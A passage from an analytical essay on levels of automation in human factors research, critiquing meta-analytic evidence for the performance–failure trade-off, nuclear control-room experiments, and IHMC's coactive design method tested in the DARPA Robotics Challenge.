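Onnasch and colleagues averaged the values of tau across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

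| Measure | Number of studies | Average tau | *p*, one-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on a secondary task | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The effects were all in the predicted direction. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse after the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that statistical evidence now supports the "conventional wisdom" about automation.

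That is too confident for everything except routine performance. A one-tailed test counts only effects in the predicted direction, which is defensible when researchers have a firm prediction. A two-tailed test, which allows for either direction, would double the *p* values, and only the result for routine performance would remain below the usual threshold of 0.05. Two of the eleven studies of situation awareness did find an effect in the opposite direction, with awareness rising as the degree of automation increased.

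The best-supported result is also the least informative for designers because, as Onnasch and colleagues point out, companies rarely put automation into service unless it improves ordinary performance or lowers workload. The useful prediction is how people perform when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues had nine studies of this, and five showed the expected decline.

The workload result may be stronger than it looks. The analysis lists a tau of +0.80 for Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, which means workload rose with automation. That is hard to reconcile with their report of lower workload when the computer helped choose a strategy, which it does mainly at the higher levels. If the sign is wrong, the average tau for workload should be about −0.38.

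### A boundary between informing and deciding

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for conditions that strengthened the trade-off. They separately examined six experiments in which automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action. The average tau in these experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 across all the studies. Like Endsley and Kiris, they suspected that people lose track of a situation when they stop making the choices themselves.

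Only two of the six experiments have a value for performance after a breakdown, −0.816 and −1, and Manzey's group in Berlin carried out both. The −0.90 is therefore weaker evidence than a result from all six would be. The boundary is a promising hypothesis, but it still needs tests in other laboratories. It agrees with the advice air traffic engineers received in 1998 that automation should do no more than suggest an action when a decision is risky.

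In one of the two Berlin experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Valves could leak, block or stick open, and sensors could fail. A student who noticed an alarm had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair. The student also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

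One group worked without help. The others had a computer program that only diagnosed the fault, also listed the necessary actions, or did both and carried out the actions once the student agreed. All the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant tanks, flow meters and graphs, each showing its data for ten seconds after a click.

Automated help improved performance and reduced workload, by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. Students who had used the most automated program had difficulty when they returned to manual work. These results match the lumberjack effect. Manzey and colleagues also looked for complacency, in which people fail to check the automation, and for errors in which people follow its wrong advice. Both appeared with all three programs, but their strength did not depend on the degree of automation.

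The meta-analysis nevertheless lists a tau of −0.707 between the degree of automation and situation awareness in this experiment. Tau takes this value when a manual group does best and three automated groups tie. Because the analysis ranks manual work as the lowest degree of automation, the value probably reflects the difference between having a program and not having one. It would not help a designer choose among the three programs.

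Earlier studies with a similar program suggest that other factors matter more for this kind of error. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in one study and 75 per cent in another. People who had never seen the program fail were more likely to accept its diagnosis without checking.

Another experiment on the same kind of task, by Lorenz and colleagues, went against the prediction. After a breakdown, people who had worked with a program that acted unless they vetoed it did better than people who had worked with one that only recommended actions. The first group seems to have spent more time checking the program. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice had a strong effect. Even so, some people may watch a machine more closely because it will act on its own.

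### Four studies without students

Jamieson and Skraaning, who design and test control rooms for nuclear plants, accepted the choice of the 18 studies but questioned what those studies could show about difficult work. In their 2018 response to Kaber, they pointed out that only four of the studies had used participants other than students. They listed those four beside their own not-yet-published experiment. Each value of tau is for routine performance.

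| Study | Participants | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel without expertise in the task | −0.816 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military personnel with some relevant expertise, doing a task imagined for the future | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots in a full simulator | 1 |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, then unpublished | Licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator | 0 |

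Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence that levels predict performance in complex work. The five values average 0.04, while the values for routine performance in the twelve student experiments that have one average 0.66. They remark that removing the four exceptions would make the model look better for tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

The five values are too few and too scattered to establish this contrast. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for their average runs from −0.76 to 0.84, which includes the student average, so the values are compatible with no effect or with quite a strong one. Some of the zeros may also come from small samples. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, and Cummings and Mitchell tested three at each level.

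The table also has almost no data on failures. Among the four published studies, only Metzger and Parasuraman's has a value for performance after a breakdown, and it is 0. Onnasch and colleagues reported that participants' expertise did not change the trade-off, but they could hardly have detected a change when only one study of experts measured both sides of the trade-off.

The entry for Sarter and Schroeder leaves out what may be the best evidence for the trade-off among experts. Their airline pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Manzey and colleagues recount that both aids helped when they were right, but that pilots did worse with wrong information than with no aid, and worst when it came from the more automated aid. The meta-analysis counts only complete breakdowns as failures, so it has no value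 for this result under failure, and the result is also missing from Jamieson and Skraaning's table.

### Kaber's practical defence

Kaber had defended levels as handy and as the best researchers could offer. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether anyone trusts levels enough to use them in designing safety-critical equipment.

They concede that for simple work environments, the meta-analysis supports using levels to make "valid, reliable and useful predictions". That is more than their title, which refers to throwing out the baby, would suggest. Kaber's defence is therefore reasonable when limited to simple work. An engineer has some evidence for using levels to design a routine task that a novice can learn in an afternoon, but very little for using them to design a reactor's control room.

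Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence weakens the case for designers using levels to predict how an operator will perform. It does much less to weaken the case for using them as Kaber recommends, early in a design, to list possible ways to divide a task, because that use doesn't require predictions.

The lack of a replacement justifies keeping a weak predictor only if it is better than no predictor, and nobody has shown that levels of automation meet this standard for failures in complex work. A misleading prediction can be worse than none if it leads a company to skip an expensive test with real operators. Jamieson and Skraaning also warn that replacement models built solely on teamwork or trust could restrict designers in the same way.

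The 18 experiments are also a poor basis for the finer models Kaber wanted. A model that distinguishes more levels needs to predict how much performance changes from one level to the next, and the original papers rarely reported that. Unless researchers ran larger experiments, dividing three levels into six would also leave fewer participants at each level, so more of the differences would fail to reach significance and the analysis would record them as ties.

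### Licensed crews and a valve that stayed open

Jamieson and Skraaning published their own experiment in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a simulator that reproduced a nuclear control room. Each crew carried out test procedures on a pressure-relief system manually and with a computerized procedure system at three degrees of automation.

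The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation will lower workload, reduce situation awareness and impair performance when something fails. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on performance during failures, and situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. They advised designers to be careful about applying predictions from simple work to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the experiment had not tested the prediction. Their main objection was that the fault was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage faults might well be more useful during a fault when it is more automated, so one would not expect higher automation to make the crews perform worse.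 A proper test would make the system itself stop working or recommend a wrong step.

This is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a test of how people take over after automation breaks down. It is weaker if failure includes cases where the automation works as designed but people misunderstand it. In his NASA talk, Wickens himself counts automation as failing when it acts in ways its user does not expect, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. A crew that relied on the procedure system to notice an open valve it could not detect would be in a similar position. The two sides need to agree on which failures the prediction covers before they can use an experiment to settle their disagreement.

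Another problem is that a valve stayed open in all four scenarios, though the valve and the cause varied. By the second scenario, an experienced crew would probably have been looking for a fault. The prediction is strongest for a first, unexpected failure, which each crew could experience only once.

Wickens and colleagues also doubt the finding on situation awareness. The original researchers measured it by asking operators to rate which plant measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and can know it from training without looking at the screen. The questions came after each scenario, so the answers might also reflect what the crew had worked out by the end. The rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence that more automation helps people follow a changing situation.

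The operators' own ratings fit the prediction better. They reported significantly worse problems with being out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues argue that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. They may be right, because operators can notice that keeping up has become harder before they make a mistake. But people sometimes dislike equipment that does them no harm, and the performance data did not confirm the operators' concern.

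With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If higher automation had slowed six crews and sped up two, for example, the researchers could not have ruled out chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur in about 29 per cent of experiments even if automation made no difference. The sample was large enough to reveal trends in the awareness ratings and in opinions about being out of the loop, but it could reliably detect only large effects.

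Lastly, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. Wickens and colleagues quote the 2019 article on this point. But the 2018 table lists a routine value of 0 for what appears to be the same experiment. If it is the same one, the fifth value in that table does not belong there, and the argument about routine performance in experts depends on the other four.

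In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their conclusion. They still warned designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work was lacking.

### What a null result in experts shows

The nuclear experiment shows that higher automation does not always greatly impair experienced crews. These crews had a working procedure system, had seen this type of fault before, and had an established way of working together. In those conditions, a prediction of severe performance loss based on the degree of automation alone would have been wrong, which counts against using the trade-off as a general rule.

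The result does not show that experts are immune, because neither a tau of 0 nor a non-significant difference rules out a harmful effect. To rule one out, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless and then test enough crews to exclude anything larger. If a ten-second delay in closing a valve is acceptable but a minute is not, the experiment has to be able to exclude a one-minute delay.

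The experiment also does not show what protected the crews, if anything did. Expertise is one possibility, but a good display, the slow pace of a test procedure or the presence of colleagues could have the same effect. Giving novices and licensed operators the same task would help separate the effect of expertise from these others, though the task would have to be simplified because novices could not run a full control room.

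Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the burden of proof lies with anyone who offers designers a prediction. But Wickens and colleagues are right that whether the trade-off occurs in real work is still an open question. They also complain, with some justification, that Jamieson and Skraaning questioned the methods of studies that supported the trade-off but not the methods of those that contradicted it. A cautious designer would treat the trade-off as a risk to test for.

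### Later work on nuclear procedures

Further research on nuclear procedures has not settled the dispute. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that the more automated versions improved performance and lowered mental workload but reduced situation awareness. These results agree with the meta-analysis, but the finding on awareness contradicts the nuclear experiment, even though both studies concern procedures in nuclear plants.

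Hall et al. (2023) found only partial support for their predictions about different types of computer-based procedure. Some of the benefits appeared with an intermediate type, which displayed indicators of the plant's state but had no controls for operating it. The simplest type only puts the text of a paper procedure on a screen. If an intermediate type is best, tau would tend to understate the effect of the design or miss it.

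Researchers still organize their work by levels. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how levels affect workload and trust. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) proposes a set of levels for a new generation of plants. Engineers in the industry that produced the sharpest criticism still find levels convenient for describing designs, much as Kaber expected.

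The experiment that Wickens and colleagues asked for is also feasible. Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, had already studied what operators do when the procedure system fails. An experiment that tested such a failure at several degrees of automation, with enough licensed crews, would answer the main objection to the 2019 study.

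### Whether a better display can soften the fall

If people recover badly from failures because they do not know what the automation is doing, a designer might keep the high degree of automation and show them what it is doing. Researchers call this transparency. Wickens uses the word both for an explanation of what a machine is doing and why, and for a clear view of the data it is using. He hopes transparency will provide "a free lunch", meaning that people recover better from failures and keep the benefits of automation in routine work.

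He describes two relevant experiments. In one, participants moved a simulated NASA robotic arm past obstacles. Some steered by hand with no guidance, some followed an orange line that showed the correct path, and some let an autopilot follow the line. The guidance was perfect for six trials, but on the seventh it used the wrong coordinates and led the arm into a table. The warning about nearby hazards also failed.

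The autopilot produced the best results when the guidance was correct and the worst when it was wrong. The line alone helped in routine work and did little harm on the last trial. This supports the boundary between informing people and acting for them, because both groups received the same wrong path but only the group without the autopilot had to steer along it. It also suggests a simple remedy, automating less, but routine work would then be slower and less accurate.

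The other experiment tested transparency. In it, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used a program that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The recommendations were all sound at first, but then the program recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. An ordinary radar screen shows aircraft from above, so a controller cannot see from the picture whether a climb is safe. Half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes.

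Participants without the side view did much worse on the first failure than they had when the program was right. Performance dropped far less among those who had the view, and they did slightly better in routine work. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly, which suggests that they recovered better because they understood the situation better. The result is also some evidence that people experienced in the job are vulnerable to a first failure, contrary to what one might conclude from the nuclear crews.

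However, the side view might have helped simply because it showed altitude in a form the controllers otherwise lacked, which could be useful even without automation. A better test of whether understanding the machine matters would be a display that showed why the program had chosen a climb but added no information about the traffic.

The experiment also tested failures at only one degree of automation. It shows that a display can reduce the harm a failure does to performance, but not that it reduces the additional harm at a higher degree of automation, which is the lumberjack effect. Wickens acknowledges that "the full experiment remains to be done". That experiment would compare a program that only warns of conflicts with one that also recommends manoeuvres, each with and without the side view, and make both fail. If the side view removed the difference in performance after the two programs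 failed, a designer would have good reason to work on the display before lowering the level.

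## The proposal to design for interdependence instead

In the air traffic experiment that Wickens described, a side view of the aircraft helped people recover from bad advice, although the program's level of automation stayed the same. Coactive design is a method for finding improvements of that kind. The designer first asks what people and machines need from each other to do a job together, and then decides what to automate. Much of the research comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) is written for engineers who want robots to act as teammates but find most advice about teamwork too abstract to build from. Coactive design tries to specify how people and machines can "get along together", as Dekker and Woods had wanted.

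### Dependence and interdependence

The method starts from capacity, which means the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. To fetch a drink alone, a robot must be able to find the refrigerator, open it and recognize the can, and it must have enough battery charge. If it lacks any of these capacities, it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which people and machines manage such dependencies in a shared activity.

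Some of these relationships are hard, meaning that the work cannot proceed without them. A robot that can't open doors needs someone to open them. Others are soft, meaning that they help but aren't required. A robot that can find its own way along a corridor may still get there sooner if someone warns it that the far end is blocked. Johnson and colleagues believe that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft relationships, though they offer this as an observation and give no measurements.

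One relationship can create the need for another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate, for example, has to tell the dog where to go. Help probably requires something in return wherever one party helps another, so designers can look for side effects in those places. This makes the account more practical than the general warning against the substitution myth.

### Observability, predictability and directability

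Three requirements follow from relying on somebody else:

- **Observability:** each party can see what matters about the other's condition, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

On the airliner near the storm, observability might mean that the captain can see how old the weather data are. The computer is predictable if the captain knows it will always ask before turning, and directable if the captain can move the middle detour twenty miles further on. The requirements also apply to the captain. If the captain plans to descend, there must be a way to enter that plan, or the computer will keep working out detours for the old altitude.

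Bradshaw and colleagues had already complained about what Woods calls "strong silent automation", which doesn't show people what it is doing or when it will finish. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so when something went wrong they lacked the context to identify the problem. They also had trouble understanding why the robot had made certain decisions.

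Too much information can cause as much trouble as too little, so more of each property is not always better. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide enough to support the relationships they have chosen. Designers still have to work out how much is enough through judgement and testing.

### The analysis step by step

The main tool is the interdependence analysis table. To fill it in, a designer needs an ordinary breakdown of the task and some knowledge of who will do the work and under what conditions.

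1. List the work, divided into tasks and subtasks.
2. Write down the capacities that each subtask requires, such as what someone must sense, interpret, decide or do.
3. List the possible teams. Each alternative names one party as the performer and the others as supporters, and the next alternative swaps them.
4. Rate every performer's ability to do the work and every supporter's ability to help.
5. Trace the workable combinations through the table, from the first capacity to the last.
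6. Choose which relationships to support, and derive from each one who must be able to observe, predict or direct what.
7. Build something that meets those requirements, then check what it has done to the rest of the table.

The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
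| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, because the performer falls short |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the sixth step with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, which a person could often judge from a picture. For that help to work, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), the answer had to change where the robot drove (directability), and the robot had to ask before it went on (predictability). Fong used a handheld screen that showed a photograph with a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided.

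A designer could not derive the handheld screen from the table alone. Johnson and colleagues concede that choosing a mechanism will probably remain "more of an art than a science", and Sheridan said much the same of designing large systems.

### Planning footsteps by level

Suppose a humanoid robot has to walk across debris to reach a fire hose. Its distant operator sees the scene only through the robot's sensors, with a delay of at least half a second. In 2018, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich used footstep planning to compare levels of automation with interdependence. In this version of the example, the delay and its effect on balance come from the 2014 article, while the other details and the ratings are invented.

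On the 2000 version of the scale, a designer could choose among these arrangements:

| Level | How the robot gets its footsteps |
|---|---|
| 3 | The computer offers a few paths, and the operator picks one |
| 4 | The computer suggests one path, and the operator decides whether to use it |
| 5 | The computer suggests one path, and the robot walks it if the operator approves |
| 8 | The computer plans the path, the robot walks it, and the operator hears about it only on request |

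The choice of level matters because it determines whether the robot may start walking without permission. But suppose the designer picks level 5. In one version, the screen displays "path found" above a button. In another, it shows every planned footprint on a model of the debris, and the operator can drag a footprint off a loose board before approving the path. Both versions are at level 5, but in the first, an operator who has noticed the loose board can avoid it only by refusing the whole path.

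Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy would distinguish the two versions, because an operator who moves a footprint shares in generating the path. It would not specify what the operator must see to know that the board is loose.

### The same footsteps by interdependence

The interdependence table divides the job into capacities and considers the robot and the human in both roles.

| Required capacity | Robot performs | Human supports | Human performs | Robot supports |
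|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the ground | Green | Red | Red | Red |
| Judge whether a surface will hold | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Place footsteps that the legs can reach | Green | Green | Orange | Orange |
| Take the steps and stay upright | Green | Red | Red | Red |

Only the robot can scan the ground, since the operator isn't there, or keep its balance, since a correction that arrives half a second late is useless. Johnson and colleagues concluded the same about their own robot, and put a great deal of effort into its walking algorithm because nobody could rescue it.

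The middle rows allow more options. The robot can judge a surface alone or with the human's help, or the human can judge it from the scan. The robot can place the footsteps alone or with the human's suggestions, or the human can place them while the robot checks that its legs will reach. With three options in each row, there are nine paths through the table.

On the path where the robot does the planning and the human helps it judge surfaces, the operator needs one picture that shows both the ground and the planned footprints. It should also show the robot's estimate of its own position, since an error there puts every footprint in the wrong place. The footprints have to appear before the robot moves, and the operator has to know what kinds of surface will make it stop and ask. The operator also needs a way to move a footprint or rule out a surface.

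The last requirement affects the algorithm as well as the screen, because the planner must hold a corrected footstep fixed and plan the others around it. A planner that can only produce a complete path from start to finish cannot do this. An engineer who discovers the requirement after writing the planner may have to rewrite it, which is a good reason to do the analysis first.

| Design question | Answer from the level | Answer from the interdependence analysis |
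|---|---|---|
| May the robot walk without approval? | No at levels 3 to 5, yes at level 8 | None from the ratings |
| What must the operator see before approving? | None | The ground, the footprints and the robot's estimated position |
| Must the planner accept a changed footstep? | None | Yes, if the operator is to correct it |
| Can the operator help with balance? | None | No, because of the delay |

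The analysis answers more of the questions, but it leaves out permission. The colours record what the robot and the operator can do. Whether a robot that can cross the debris alone should need approval first depends on how serious a fall would be and who would be responsible for it. Johnson and colleagues allow for rules and authority in their definition of interdependence, so a designer can add a requirement for approval, but the ratings don't show whether to add one.

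### The hose and the script

The main evidence for coactive design comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each remotely operated a simulated Atlas humanoid robot, which had to walk over mud, hills and debris, connect a hose to a spigot and turn on the valve, and drive a car. Teams did each task five times, without knowing the layouts or object positions beforehand.

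The IHMC team designed its system using the coactive method and won with 52 points out of a possible 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) came second with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) third with 34. DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots, but the IHMC team accepted a penalty for sending more data to its operator. The penalty was slight, as the team scored 95 on the bandwidth measure, where higher is better and the best score was 99.

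The team's work on the hose shows how the method works in practice. The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting by recording a successful attempt and playing it back as a script. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator play the script one step at a time and preview each movement. But one bad step still meant abandoning the script and recording another. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

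A simple formula shows what the first script lacked. Let *r* be the chance that the robot grasps the hose correctly, *d* the chance that the operator notices a bad grasp, and *h* the chance that the operator then puts it right. The chance of success is

*S* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*dh*.

With invented values of 0.8 for both *r* and *h*, success is 80 per cent if the operator notices none of the bad grasps, 88 per cent if the operator notices half of them, and 96 per cent if the operator notices them all. The skill of the robot and the operator stays the same across all three cases, so the improvement comes from *d*, which depends on the display and on whether the script leaves time to look.

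In the competition, the team ran 50 scripts over the five hose runs, and half of them needed some intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times per run to check them and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered from every failure. If any failure had ended a run, and scripts failed independently at that rate, a ten-script run would have had only about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding (0.84¹⁰). This figure is rough because some scripts may have been second attempts, but recovery clearly mattered a great deal.

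The team also kept a control that a designer who removed rarely used features would have cut. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, which turned green for positions the real arm could reach and red for those it couldn't. The other 1 per cent moved individual joints. This method was clumsier, but Johnson and colleagues calculate that they would have failed three of the five hose runs without it.

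### What the competition proves

IHMC's 13-point win is respectable evidence that a team can build a very good system with coactive design, but much weaker evidence that the method caused the win. The teams also differed in their walking algorithms, programmers and operators, and IHMC's and WPI's robots each fell 12 times.

Other teams arrived at similar designs independently. When MIT's team competed with a real Atlas in December 2013, its operators specified what they wanted by fitting models of objects to the sensor data, and a planner worked out the motion. The IHMC operator had placed a virtual hose in a model of the scene in much the same way. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented their features without the method. They claim only that it provides criteria for judging such results and makes them repeatable, though one team's victory cannot demonstrate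 repeatability.

The later phases of the competition used physical robots. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team finished first or second in each of the three phases. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but the same organization competed each time, so its general skill could explain all three results. Johnson (2015) lists reliable hardware and sound software practices among the lessons of the second phase, alongside designing for teamwork. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that a joint team from WPI and Carnegie Mellon was the only one at the finals to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue.

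The method has a mixed record as a source of warnings. The interdependence table for the hose showed that the robot could not verify its own grasp, and Johnson and colleagues point out that the table therefore indicated what might go wrong with the script. But the team wrote the script anyway and learned of the problem from what they call "many frustrating failures". The table helped explain the mistake but did not prevent it. People who had written about the substitution myth for years still automated a subtask and overlooked the checking that this removed.

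Johnson (2016) describes the approach as validated in work with unmanned aircraft. "Validated" here seems to mean that engineers used the approach successfully, not that it was shown to beat an alternative. Johnson and colleagues neither report nor cite a direct comparison with a design based on levels. They cite one of their earlier experiments, in which design choices affected performance, but it doesn't show that the tables lead engineers to better choices.

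A fair comparison would be expensive but possible. Several groups of engineers could receive the same simulated robot and the same few months to work on it. Half the groups would design from a scheme of levels and half from interdependence tables. Operators who had built neither kind of system would then run the same tasks on each, including some the engineers had not expected. If the systems designed from tables recovered from more failures, the difference could be attributed to the method.

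Such a study should also count the operator's effort. The hose runs had one operator for one robot, and sixteen pauses and corrections in a full 30-minute run would mean one about every two minutes. A military service that wants one person to supervise ten aircraft cannot rely on that much operator effort for resilience. Johnson and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not directly address the burden of joint activity, although they expect the analysis to help designers put effort where it is most useful.

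### Whether this escapes function allocation

Johnson and colleagues present the method as an alternative to dividing up tasks. They quote March, Simon and Guetzkow on the problem of assigning tasks: "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". A designer who only assigns tasks may therefore think there is no coordination left to design.

But the first column of ratings shows who is able to do a task, which is what Fitts and his colleagues asked in 1951. The team could have used the Fitts list to decide who should recognize the hose. People recognize a hose easily, so the team gave that job to the operator and saved months of programming. This was sensible, since they had nine months to prepare. Johnson and colleagues add that an algorithm "would never be as reliable as the human", though the 1951 report had warned against such forecasts.

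So coactive design includes function allocation, and is better for it. De Winter and Dodou's complaint that theories of complementarity don't help a designer decide what to automate therefore doesn't apply to it. Using the table's ratings of abilities, the IHMC team could decide to automate balance, leave recognition to the operator, and let either the robot or the operator position the hand.

The method still adds substantially to an ordinary allocation, which names only one performer for each function. Its table also records who could help, and keeps the other performers available in case the first one fails. The term *d* in the formula for the hose is a property of the connection between people and machines, so it has no place in a list of what each does well.

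The added columns answer only part of Dekker and Woods's objection to fixed strengths and weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues say that the table must change as the design does, and they rated the operator as able to see the hose only after they had built a video display. This covers changes that the designers make. But an operator who loses skill after a year of watching scripts would go from green to yellow even if nobody changed the design, so someone has to rate the operator again.

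### Rivals or complements

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) both reject levels of autonomy and use them. They write that the challenges of teamwork "deny the intrinsic validity of any levels of autonomy concept". Yet they begin an interdependence analysis from a slightly altered version of level 6 of the 1978 scale, and say that a designer can analyse any other level in the same way.

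Johnson and colleagues give the example of one level of automation at which the human asks for options, the computer finds them, and the human then asks it to select one. Their analysis adds that the human needs the computer's reasons and its confidence in the choice, and that the computer needs the human's preferences and any constraints on the activity. They conclude that if the designer let the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, the human would lose some control over the selection and would no longer see the options.

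The first loss is real, but the second is avoidable because a computer can choose an option and still display the ones it rejected. The analysis has identified something to protect, but it hasn't shown that a higher level must sacrifice it. Protecting it while raising the level is close to how defenders of levels want designers to work. Endsley's oversight model already lets a designer raise the level and improve the interface separately, and Kaber combines taxonomies with methods from the critics. Among the critics, Jamieson and Skraaning "heartily agree" with Kaber's opening of the field to models of teamwork and trust.

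The defenders can also point out that the footstep table does not settle the question of permission. The critics themselves distinguish self-directedness, which levels mostly describe, from self-sufficiency, which the colours describe, so a designer needs both levels and colours.

A critic could accept all this and still see no need for the scale. A designer can write "the robot waits for approval before it walks" in the specification, and calling that level 5 adds nothing an engineer needs. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues doubted that levels were useful to designers beyond labelling. That seems right for engineers working on one robot, but not for a regulator.

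When a designer chooses a level matters more than whether the specification includes one. A designer who chooses level 5 first may build a planner with a yes-or-no button, and find out later that moving one footstep requires a different planner. Analyzing interdependence first avoids that mistake, but it requires a task breakdown and a fair idea of what the people and machines can do, and nobody may have either at the earliest stage of a project. Levels take little effort to apply, so a designer can use them at that point, provided that he or she treats the chosen level as provisional and completes the interdependence table before anyone writes the algorithm.

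The two methods could also be combined for software agents. An agent that asks for help only when it is stuck, but lets its user step in at any moment, did not fit the Knight First Amendment Institute's five levels. An interdependence analysis can easily describe it. The user needs to see the work in progress, know what will make the agent ask for help, and have a way to change its plan. A developer could derive those requirements from an interdependence analysis table and still state the user's role as a level, so customers know how much supervision the developer expects.
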